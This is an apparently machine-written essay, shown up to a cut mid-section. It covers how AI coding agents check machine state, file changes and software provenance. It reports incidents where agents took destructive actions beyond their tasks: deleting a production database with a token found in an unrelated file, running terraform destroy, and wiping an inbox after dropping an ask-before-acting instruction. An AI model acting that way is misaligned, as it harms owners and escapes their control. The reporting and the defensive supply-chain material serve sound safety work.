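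(0.98 × 0.001) ÷ (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02) ≈ 5%

The figures are invented, but they show how much one quick check can change an agent's confidence. An agent that skips the listing remains 98% sure the folder is there and carries on as if it were.

A language model works from the text of the session instead of calculating these probabilities. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that it can act differently in two sessions containing the same evidence because the wording differs. They built a separate program that calculates the belief state and shows the model only the result. This improved the model's decisions on two small test problems. But the program needs a list of every possible state and the probability of each observation in each state, which nobody could write for a whole Linux server.

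*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version that would be easier to apply. It trains a model to keep a short text record of its progress, the actions it has already tried at the current stage, and the observations it predicts it will need. Across eight test environments, the model completed 81.0% of tasks, and the average number of steps fell from 13.0 to 9.5. But the method discards whatever the model predicts it won't need, and it may be hard to predict what will be needed on a half-rebuilt server.

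### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to Gupta's analysis, summarized in WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent's command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent didn't notice and started moving files into it.

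On Windows, moving a file to a destination that doesn't exist renames the file instead. The agent therefore gave each file the same new name, and each one overwrote the last until only one remained. When Gupta couldn't find the files, the agent tried to retrieve them from the folder that had never existed.

The agent wrongly believed that the folder existed. Gupta identifies the missing safeguard as a *read-after-write check* (here, listing the folder before using it). A move command that refused to overwrite existing files would also have helped, because it would have stopped at the second file.

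According to AInauten's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, an agent that was undoing an earlier error mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

A failed observation can be as misleading as a failed command. *Critical Workspace Sync Failure*, an unconfirmed report on Google's developer forum, describes software that took a timed-out read to mean that a folder was empty and then deleted the project's files. A timeout gives no information about the folder's contents, so the agent should treat them as unknown and retry the read.

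### The wrong state file

Terraform keeps a *state file* listing the cloud servers and other resources it manages. Without this file, it can't match a server it created last year to its description in today's configuration.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, describes what happened when he used Claude Code with the wrong state file. On February 26, 2026, he was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the Terraform setup that ran the course platform, but he added it to that setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

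Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the course platform and began creating all of its resources again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but some duplicates already existed. He asked the agent to find and delete only those.

Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then decided that running `terraform destroy` would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one.

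| Stage | What the state file listed | What was on AWS | What Terraform did or would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run on the new computer | Nothing | The course platform | Began creating a second copy |
| After Grigorev stopped the agent | The duplicates | The course platform and the duplicates | `destroy` would have removed the duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the old folder | The course platform | The course platform and any remaining duplicates | `destroy` removed the course platform |

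The command deleted a database and its automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of student work, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. AWS staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion required a second one, replacing the record of the duplicates with an old but accurate record of the course platform. Both Grigorev and the agent believed that `destroy` would affect only the duplicates. Grigorev considered the agent's reasoning logical and let it continue.

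Several safeguards were missing. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests. He has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and he now runs every Terraform command himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Each night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

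### A deletion meant for the test system

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in *staging*, a test copy of the service, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

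The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, which deleted the production data in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model asked to explain an action can write a plausible reason that played no part in it. But Railway published the same deletion request, and nobody disputes that the agent deleted production data while working on a staging task.

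Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks or environments. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment. He conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make this choice clear, and that Crane's token had the broadest access available.

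Crane also believed that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane confirming this on April 27. As with Grigorev's snapshot, the customer's screen showed no recent backup even though the provider still had one. After a loss like this, an agent or owner should ask the provider before giving up on the data.

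Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API didn't. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee tells another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13, that the API documentation describes such deletions as permanent. The agent could have read that documentation. Since the incident, deletions through the API also take 48 hours to become final.

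### Comparing before changing

System administrators have a standard routine for avoiding such mistakes. They read the current state, compare it with the state they want, review the differences, apply the changes, and read the state again.

Terraform automates much of this, using configuration files that describe the desired state. The command `terraform plan` looks up each resource in the state file, compares it with the configuration, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. The operator can review this list before running `terraform apply`, and can also save the plan and apply exactly that plan later. Terraform will reject a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made.

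In Grigorev's case, the first plan contained the warning he needed, but he had let the agent run `plan` and `apply` without reviewing the list of proposed changes in between. He also didn't review a list of what `destroy` would delete. Running `terraform plan -destroy` would have shown him that it included the production database.

A Terraform plan can miss existing resources that aren't in the state file. If someone enlarges a listed database by hand, Terraform normally detects the change when it looks the database up. But it doesn't look for a new server that someone created through the AWS website, because that server isn't in the file. Grigorev now keeps the state file in Amazon's online storage so that every computer uses the same copy. This prevents a repeat of the two-computer problem, but the shared file can still omit resources created outside Terraform.

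The same routine works for a single configuration file. For the booking site's nginx configuration, it might look like this:

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Read | Print the new server's configuration and list its open ports |
| Compare | Compare the configuration with last month's backup |
| Review | Show the owner the differences and ask what has changed since the backup |
| Apply | Save the agreed configuration and reload nginx |
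| Read again | Load the booking page, then check that the staff page refuses a connection from outside the office |

The last step has to test what the owner cares about. If the agent only checked that nginx was running, it would miss an open staff page.

The agent also has to know what state a successful operation leaves behind. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user called meirelon reports deleting volumes and then finding them still on the list. The deletions had worked, but the 48-hour period hadn't yet passed, and the success message hadn't mentioned the delay. The user concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them.

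None of this helps if the agent can skip the check. Railway's website lets customers review a list of pending changes before applying them, but the agent at PocketOS called the API directly. The check is reliable only if it is built into every route, or if the agent's token doesn't permit the routes that lack it.

### Writing only if the file hasn't changed

Even an accurate reading can go out of date before the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent reads the nginx configuration at 10:00 and starts preparing a new version. At 10:02, the owner adds a rule that blocks an abusive visitor. When the agent saves its version at 10:05, it erases the owner's rule, and neither of them sees an error.

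A *conditional write* prevents this by using the file's digest, which changes if any byte does.

1. The agent reads the file, and the harness records its digest.
2. The agent prepares the new version.
3. When the agent tries to save it, the harness calculates the digest of the file now on disk.
4. If the two digests match, the harness saves the new version. If they don't, it refuses, and the agent has to read the file again and redo its change.

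In the example, the digests differ because of the owner's rule, so the harness blocks the write. The agent then reads the new rule and includes it.

Another program could still change the file in the short gap between steps 3 and 4. To close that gap, the harness needs a lock that every program writing to the file uses, or a storage service that compares and writes in a single operation. Saving the new version as a temporary file and then swapping it into place prevents a crash from leaving a half-written file, but it doesn't detect someone else's changes.

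Half-written and empty files are a concern. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, the user _Z11 reports that a batch edit by Google's coding tool emptied much of a project and that the undo function didn't restore it. A forum reply said the problem couldn't be reproduced. _Z11 asked for the tool to read each file completely before opening it for writing, replace it with the complete new version in one step, and stop if many files suddenly shrink.

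Conditional writes also miss conflicts between different files. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested this in NP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work on the same code at the same time. One agent changed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in cents, while another agent, working in a separate file and a separate copy of the project, wrote code that used the field. The changes merged without a conflict, but the combined program was wrong. A digest check would have found nothing, because neither agent had touched the other's file.

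Without coordination, Claude Opus 4.8 produced a working result in none of 15 runs. A warning that a teammate might be editing something didn't help. When the second agent received the exact change in advance, along with instructions to merge after the first agent, all 15 runs succeeded. With the same help, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five of its runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. The warning was vaguer than the advance instructions and came later, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

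### What summaries leave out

An agent can lose an accurate observation when it summarizes a long session or hands its findings to another agent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured the loss in handoffs. They planted 73 pairs of contradictory figures in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, then had three models look for problems. Either a single agent read everything, or a lead agent had to assign the reading to workers and rely on their reports.

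| | Single agent | Lead with workers |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures read by someone | 50.2% | 68.7% |
| Both figures available to the agent writing the report | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| Contradiction reported | 16.2% | 13.2% |

The workers read more but passed on too little. A worker who sees only one of two contradictory figures has no reason to consider it important. When one worker had read both figures, the team reported the contradiction 34.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, the team reported it 10.0% of the time, compared with 18.9% for a single agent.

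Something similar could easily happen on the booking server. One worker finds port 8000 for the application in the nginx backup, and another finds port 8001 in the application's settings. Each reports that its file looks fine, and the lead never learns that nginx will send visitors to the wrong port. The lead could prevent this by asking both workers for the exact port number.

Summarizing a session can also silently remove constraints on the task, according to research by Salle and others that Zhang and colleagues cite. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* gives a second-hand example in which an agent deleted much of the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta engineer, after a summary dropped her instruction to ask before acting. A rule like that is safer in a hook or in an access token's permissions, which a summary can't remove. The agent can recheck facts about the machine after a summary, before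 it changes anything that depends on them.

### When a saved note is the right source

The agent can't check every fact by looking at the machine again. Suppose the booking site's code supports two payment services and the owner has decided to stop using one of them. If the old code is still there and nobody recorded the decision in the project, the agent can't discover that decision by inspecting the server. It has to find a note elsewhere or ask the owner.

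Muku tested this in a separate NP-Bench experiment. The test project had two login modules that offered the same function, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. An agent recorded the team's decision in a note during the first session, and a new agent had to choose a module in a later session. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose the wrong module in all five runs without the note, but chose correctly every time with it.

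The size of that drop depends partly on the setup. The agents without the note described the choice as a tie, but they were wrong ten times out of ten, which would happen only about once in 1,000 experiments if they were picking at random. Something, such as the modules' names or order, must have led them to the unapproved module. If the team had approved that module instead, the agents might have made few mistakes even without a note. The experiment still shows that both models used the note when they had it, and a stronger model couldn't have worked out the decision from the code.

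The note in the experiment was also correct, current and about the question the agent faced. Real notes are messier, and many mix decisions with observations. A note that the owner wants the staff page restricted to the office records a decision, so the agent can rely on it when restoring the rule, unless the owner has since changed it. Another note might record an observation, such as the office's IP address being 203.0.113.7. The agent should confirm that address before using it, because it may have changed if the firm switched internet providers. Dating each note and recording who made the decision or which command produced the observation would make the two easier to tell apart.

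## Checking an artifact: digests, signatures, provenance and reproducible builds

Suppose the agent rebuilding the booking site has downloaded the payment company's installer instead of writing one from memory. The file still may not be the one the company published. It may have come from a lookalike site, or an intruder may have replaced the original on the real site.

The agent can compare the file's digest with one from a trusted place, verify a signature, and read a signed record of how the company built the file. Each check compares the file with an expected value from outside it, such as a digest or the name of the right source repository. If the agent supplies that value from recall, it may accept a malicious file or reject a good one.

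### Where the expected digest comes from

On Linux, the agent can run `sha256sum` on the installer to compute its SHA-256 digest, which might be `9f2c…41ab`. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest.

The agent needs the digest of the file the company meant to publish, because a malicious installer also has a digest. If that digest is on the same web page as the download, a match rules out a damaged file, but an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the digest too. In 2016, attackers broke into the website of Linux Mint, a version of Linux, and pointed its download links to a modified disk image. Within a couple of hours they controlled about a hundred machines. The packages inside the image still had valid signatures, but these didn't cover the image as a whole.

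It's better to use a source that the same intruder couldn't have changed. For the booking site's Python packages, this is the lockfile, which the firm stored in its own repository before the crash. For the installer, it might be the owner's setup notes or a surviving server that still has the original file. A match with last year's notes shows that the company's file hasn't changed since then, though it may already have been unsafe.

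### Why a recalled digest proves nothing

A model that has only partly memorized a package name may still get it right, because names follow patterns. It can't fill in a digest this way because digests have no pattern, so unless it memorized the exact string, it can only make one up. If a recalled digest doesn't match the file's digest, the recalled one is therefore most likely wrong.

If the digest a model supplies matches the file's, that does not prove the file is an official release. The model is very unlikely to have guessed it, since the chance of guessing a SHA-256 digest is about one in 10⁷⁷. But an agent that has just run `sha256sum` already has the file's digest in its context window, and the model may copy it from there. Even a digest that the model did memorize could belong to a malicious file, because security firms publish the digests of such files so that others can recognize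 them.

A script can contain the same mistake. If an agent downloads an installer, computes its digest and then writes a setup script that requires that digest, the script will accept that installer whether or not it is genuine. The check is still useful because it ensures that later runs use the same file.

### Signatures and whose they are

With a signature, the agent doesn't need a separate trusted digest for every file. In the traditional scheme, the company generates a private key and a linked public key. It signs each installer's digest with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that digest.

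The difficulty is knowing whose key it is. An agent that downloads the public key from the same page as the installer gains very little from checking the signature. Sigstore's *Overview* also points out that the company has to protect the private key for as long as it uses it and, if the key is stolen, convince everyone to switch to a new one.

Sigstore is a free signing service backed by the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation. It replaces long-lived keys with identities, such as an email address or an automated build job.

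1. The company's signing program generates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, along with a token from a login provider such as GitHub or Google.
2. Fulcio verifies the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
3. The program signs the installer and throws away the private key.
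4. It records the digest, signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

The agent's verification software then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, whose timestamp shows that the company signed while the certificate was valid. It also compares the identity in the certificate with the one the agent expects. This comparison is easy to leave out, but without it the software would accept any valid signature, including one an attacker can put on malware through Sigstore using their own email address.

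Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that if an attacker takes over the company's login account, Fulcio may issue the attacker a certificate in the company's name. The public log makes this discoverable, but only if somebody monitors it. A signature also cannot show that the signer's software is safe.

### Old files with valid signatures

Signatures also don't show whether a file is current. Suppose the payment company found a serious flaw in version 3.1 of its component and released version 3.2. An attacker who controls a mirror (a server that redistributes the company's files) could keep offering version 3.1 with its genuine signature.

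The Update Framework's *Security* describes several attacks of this kind. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers files older than those the machine has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps offering the same files so the machine never detects an update. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that were never current at the same time.

The Update Framework (TUF) addresses these attacks with four signed lists, specified in its *Roles and metadata*. Each list has an expiration date.

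| List | Contents | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys allowed to sign each list, and how many must sign | Damage from one stolen key |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file | Altered files |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets list | Mix-and-match attacks |
| Timestamp | The digest of the current snapshot list | Freeze attacks |

The project frequently signs a new timestamp list with a short expiry time. The attacker's mirror can't produce a new one without the key, so the client notices the attack when the old list expires. The timestamp key has to be on an always-online server, where it is easier to steal. The project can keep the more powerful keys offline, so someone who steals the timestamp key still can't add a malicious file to the targets list.

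A TUF client rejects lists older than those it has already accepted, but a rebuilt server has no record of those lists, so it has less protection than the old server did. For its first update, it depends mostly on the lists' expiration dates, which work only if its clock is right. An agent should therefore set the clock before it installs anything. TUF still lets the agent restore an older version recorded in the lockfile if the project's current list includes that version.

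### From source code to finished file

If malware gets into the installer while a build server is compiling the source code, the company will sign the malware too. *in-toto* is a framework for checking the steps before the final signature.

In-toto's *Getting started* describes a *layout*, which the project's owner signs. It lists the steps in making the software, the keys of the people or machines allowed to carry out each step, and the files each step may use and produce. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of it. If the testing step's record shows that it produced a source archive with digest A, but the build step's record shows that it started from an archive with digest B, verification fails because someone changed the archive between the steps. CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* assumes that the project also uses a secure update system such as TUF, so in-toto supplements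 TUF rather than replacing it.

An agent is more likely to encounter in-toto through its attestation format. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file with a given digest. Here are the main fields, with invented values for the payment company's installer.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | `payconnect-3.2.tgz`, digest `9f2c…41ab` | Identifies the file |
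| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Identifies the kind of statement |
| `buildType` | GitHub Actions workflow | Explains how to read the build parameters |
| `externalParameters` | Repository `examplepay/payconnect`, tag `v3.2`, workflow `release.yml` | Records what the company asked the builder to build |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Source commit `4be1…`, digests of the build tools | Records what went into the build |
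| `builder.id` | GitHub's hosted build service | Identifies the platform that ran the build |

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* uses the digest in the subject to tie the statement to one particular file. Without it, an attacker could attach a genuine attestation to a different installer. The dependencies need digests for a similar reason. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* notes that a dependency declared in a project's files isn't proof of which bytes the builder downloaded.

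### How far to trust an attestation

Anyone can write a statement that a file came from a reputable source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now at version 1.2, is a specification that grades how hard such a statement would be to forge. Its build levels run from L0 to L3.

| Level | What it requires | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Anything |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Anyone can forge the provenance |
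| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | An attacker can interfere during the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | An insider at the platform can cheat, or the source code can be malicious |

A package at L3 can still contain malware, because the build levels don't assess the source code. Version 1.2 has a separate track for how a project controls changes to its source.

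SLSA's *Build* also explains how to check an attestation. The agent's software verifies the signature, confirms that the subject's digest matches the file, and looks up how far it trusts the builder. It then compares the source repository and build parameters with what it expects for that package. To set these expectations, it can accept the first release it sees and watch for changes, or the developers can publish what to expect. In the Go programming language, the package's name gives the expected repository because it is the repository's address.

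The following table applies these checks to two invented releases of the payment company's installer.

| Check | Expected | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | GitHub's build service | Match | Match |
| File digest | Same as in the attestation | Match | Match |
| Repository | `examplepay/payconnect` | Match | Match |
| Workflow file | `release.yml` | Match | Match |
| Branch or tag | A release tag | `v3.2` | Branch `tmp-51c` |

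Version 3.2 passes. If someone altered it after the build, the file digest would no longer match. Version 3.3 passes every check except the last, because it came from a temporary branch, a side copy of the code that nobody had approved for release. An agent that stops after finding a valid attestation from the right repository will install version 3.3.

### The Red Hat packages

Something very close to the second example happened on June 1, 2026, when an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages belonging to Red Hat, a maker of business Linux software. Proulx (2026) reports in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that every package had valid SLSA provenance.

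The attacker had access to a maintainer's GitHub account, probably through a stolen credential. Changes to the main branch needed a review, so the attacker instead created temporary branches, each with a new workflow file that had the same name as the real one. The nine branches that Proulx recovered from one part of the attack lasted between 1 and 73 seconds. npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch, so it accepted the packages. The attestations accurately recorded the temporary branches, but nobody checked that field.

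Proulx published this account during the investigation and inferred Red Hat's npm settings from what npm had accepted, but the attestations are in Sigstore's public log. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September.

SLSA's advice on checking provenance assumes that the attacker can't write to the source repository, but this one could. Checking the branch would have caught these packages, but it might not catch a future attacker who also creates a release tag, unless the project restricts who can create those tags. npm also offers a setting that holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Proulx thinks this would have stopped the attack, but the package's maintainers have to turn it on, and an agent installing the package can't.

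The attacker also planted files in the repositories, and these files ran malware when someone opened the code in Claude Code or the editor VS Code. An agent that downloaded one of those branches to inspect the source could have infected its own machine.

### When a repository's name changes hands

A flaw in npm that became public in October 2026 would have let an attacker publish packages without a maintainer's credentials, which the Red Hat attacker needed.

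npm's *trusted publishing* lets a maintainer authorize one GitHub workflow to publish a package, so that there is no long-lived password to steal. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), the maintainer enters the owner, the repository, the workflow's filename and an environment name. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges the token for permission to publish.

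npm identified the repository by name and didn't check the permanent number GitHub gives each repository, although that number was also in the token. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes how an attacker could have used this. Suppose a maintainer had authorized `anna/tool` and later moved the project to `toolteam/tool`. If the old name became free, an attacker could register it, add a workflow with the right filename, and publish new versions of the package.

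The security company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages open to this attack, with over a million combined monthly downloads. It carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if the maintainer had set up trusted publishing but never published through it. Bloom doesn't know whether any attackers used it.

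A package published this way would have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository, `anna/tool`. An agent that expected `toolteam/tool` would have noticed the mismatch. But a model trained before the project moved would probably recall `anna/tool`, and an agent that checked the attestation against that name would have approved the malicious version. The project's current documentation would have given the correct repository.

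In April, GitHub (2026) added permanent ID numbers to the part of its tokens that cloud services use to recognize a repository, explaining that a new owner of an old name could otherwise gain access. Bloom reported the npm flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted publishing setup now expires unless the maintainer publishes with it within 48 hours, and the first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity.

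### What a lockfile protects

If the booking site's lockfile dates from before an attack, restoring it avoids the malicious release. The package manager compares each download with the digest recorded in the lockfile, and a new version has a different digest. It is less clear whether pinning exact versions is a good general defense.

*Pinning Is Futile* (He et al., 2025) simulated how npm would have selected versions in the past under different rules. Based on the results, it argues against pinning direct dependencies, the ones a project itself lists, as a security practice. A pinned package doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates the pin. The packages it depends on may still use version ranges, so a malicious release can enter through them. In large projects, pinning direct dependencies even increased exposure to malicious updates because of how npm resolves the remaining versions.

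Writing exact versions into a manifest is therefore not enough to protect a project. Restoring the lockfile is still worthwhile because it also records indirect dependencies, but it protects the project only until the next upgrade, when the package manager may select dozens of new releases at once.

He et al. found support for coordinated pinning, in which critical open-source packages pin their own dependencies. This benefits everyone who uses those packages, but the firm that runs a booking site can't arrange coordinated pinning.

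### Rebuilding a file to check the builder

Provenance at L3 still depends on a trustworthy build platform. A *reproducible build* removes much of that dependence, because anyone can repeat the build from the same source and instructions and compare the bytes. If the original builder added malware, a rebuild without it will have a different digest.

To get identical bytes, a rebuilder needs the same source code, settings, and versions of the compiler and other tools. Debian, a major Linux distribution, records these in a `.buildinfo` file for each package. Even then, two builds that nobody has tampered with can differ for trivial reasons.

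| Cause of variation | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The program contains the date of the build | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a fixed time that many build tools use in place of the current one |
| File order | The archive stores files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files by name |
| Paths | The program contains the name of the builder's home folder | Build in a fixed folder, or remove the path |
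| Language and time zone | Sorting and date formats depend on the machine's settings | Use the same settings for every build |
| Randomness | A tool generates a random identifier | Use a fixed starting value |

Independent rebuilders run these builds on their own machines and publish the results. Many use the program rebuilderd, which also works with in-toto's software. For example, three organizations might rebuild a Debian package and all get a file with the same digest as the one on Debian's servers. An attacker would then have had to compromise Debian's build and all three rebuilds in the same way, or tamper with something they share, such as the source code or the compiler.

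A digest mismatch usually comes from an overlooked timestamp or path, so it is a reason to investigate. Mismatches stand out more as a distribution makes more of its packages reproducible. When Debian released version 9 in 2017, it announced that over 90% of its source packages could be rebuilt with identical results. Debian 13, released in 2025, includes `debian-repro-status`, which looks up the reproducibility status of the packages installed on a machine. For someone rebuilding a Debian server, that is more useful than an average for the whole distribution.

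### Why a reconstruction can't pass these checks

A rebuild and a reconstruction from memory can both produce a working file, but only the rebuild can be checked byte for byte. The rebuilder starts from the original source and can compare the result's digest with the published one. An agent that writes the payment company's installer from memory doesn't have the source. Its script will have a different digest from the official one even if it behaves identically, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the script is right.

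Signing the reconstruction wouldn't help much. The agent's harness could produce a valid attestation that the agent wrote the script at 10:15 on the new server, and the owner could use it later to trace the script's origin. But the attestation would be just as valid if the script had left out half of the official installer's steps.

How well the agent can check the nginx configuration depends on the backup. If it restores the file from last month's backup, it can compare the two digests to confirm that it copied every byte. If it rewrites the file while the backup is available, it can at least compare the two line by line. If the backup is lost, the owner has to test what the configuration does.

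### The backdoor in xz

The hardest case is an attack by someone entitled to publish the official file. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, looked into why remote logins to a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a particular key run commands on affected machines through their remote login service.

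A maintainer using the name Jia Tan published both releases, after contributing to xz for more than two years and gradually taking over much of its maintenance. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the build instructions that activated it were only in the official release archives.

If an agent had downloaded the backdoored xz 5.6.1 release and checked its digest and signature, both checks would have passed, because the file was the official one. Reproducible builds wouldn't have exposed the backdoor in a Linux distribution's package either if the rebuilders started from the same release archive, since each would have built the same backdoor.

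Comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed the extra instructions, but it would have taken a careful reader, because archives like this one routinely include generated files that aren't in the repository. Provenance from a hosted builder that made the archive directly from the repository would have prevented Jia Tan from hiding the instructions only in the archive. Jia Tan could still have put them in the repository, where other developers were more likely to see them.

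The backdoor reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but mostly missed the stable versions that companies run on their servers, because those still used older releases of xz. An agent that insisted on the newest version would have been more exposed than one that restored a lockfile or stayed with the distribution's stable packages.

### Making an agent check

Agents install too many packages for a person to check each one by hand. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom Security's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting those packages' dependencies. The figures come from Bloom's own customers, and Bloom sells protection against this kind of risk, but even a much lower number would be too many to check.

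These checks are well suited to a hook that runs before an installation. The hook could verify the digest and signature, then compare the repository and branch in the attestation with a list that the operator maintains. The model shouldn't be able to edit that list, or it could make a failed check pass by changing the expected value.

Many files have no attestation, so the hook also needs a rule for those. For example, npm doesn't offer provenance for packages built from private repositories, which may include the payment company's. Blocking every such package would prevent the agent from doing a lot of ordinary work. A more practical rule would be to block a package that used to have attestations but no longer does, and to ask the owner about new packages that have none.

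An operator could also use an in-toto layout to track the agent's own work. The layout might allow the agent to change only the nginx configuration in one step and require the owner to sign the next. The harness should hold the agent's signing key, because an agent that can read the key could sign a record of a step it never carried out. SLSA's L3 requires signing keys to be kept away from build steps for the same reason.

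None of this helps if the agent has chosen the wrong package. An attacker who registers a name that models tend to invent can publish from a real repository, with a valid signature and attestation. SLSA doesn't yet cover such lookalikes, so the agent needs other evidence about the package.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, tested a detector that estimates the probability that a model invented a package name. It combines a registry lookup with details from the package's PyPI page, such as its age, number of releases and whether it names an author. On 1,734 pieces of generated code, the extra details produced ten warnings that a registry lookup alone would not have, all about two packages that exist on PyPI. Neither package was in a public database of known malicious packages.

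The researchers don't accuse either package of being malicious, and both may simply be new projects. The detector gave them a probability of about 0.30, which is high enough for the agent to show the owner the package's page and ask whether this is the one they want, but too low to justify blocking an installation automatically.

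## When the written source is stale, wrong or hostile

An agent that always trusts files over its own recall will also trust files that are wrong. Suppose the booking site's repository has a CLAUDE.md file with an instruction to store prices as decimal numbers. To avoid rounding errors, a developer later switched the whole application to whole cents but forgot to update the file. The file comes from the right repository and has the right digest, but an agent that follows it will write code that handles money differently from the rest of the site.

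A coding agent reads an *instruction file* at the start of every session. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md, and most other agents use one called AGENTS.md. These files typically list the commands for building and testing a project, describe where things are, and set rules for new code. In experiments in 2026, agents usually followed such a file even when the project's code contradicted it.

### How often instruction files are wrong

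*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after they were added. The paper also gives examples from large, active projects. After Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its files for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days. For 24 days, a file in the repository for OpenAI's Codex CLI coding agent contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

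*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mistake in which an agent generates the first version of a configuration file and nobody reviews it. Another is leaving contradictory instructions in the file, and Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may choose between them arbitrarily.

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared instruction files with the code. They extracted 41,090 mentions of files and folders from more than 3,000 open-source projects and looked for each one in its repository. Their program couldn't find 5.3% of them, but many of those were placeholders or paths outside the project. After reviewing a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% of all mentions were real errors, compared with 3.5% in README files, which developers write for people. Slightly more than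 half of the errors in the instruction files were there when someone first wrote the line.

The researchers also followed 44,732 correct mentions for a median of 1.7 months. In that time, 2.6% became stale because someone moved or deleted what they referred to. Someone removed or corrected 61% of the stale mentions, usually in the same change that moved the code. The others had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended, so a stale line that isn't fixed immediately tends to stay.

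Xu and Wu also cite a checker that flagged at least one possibly outdated reference in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. This figure sounds much worse than the previous one because it counts every repository with at least one suspect reference. Ghimire and Damian's program flagged at least one in about 28% of projects, so the two studies roughly agree. Even a mostly correct instruction file can be wrong on the line that a task depends on.

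### Following the file over the code

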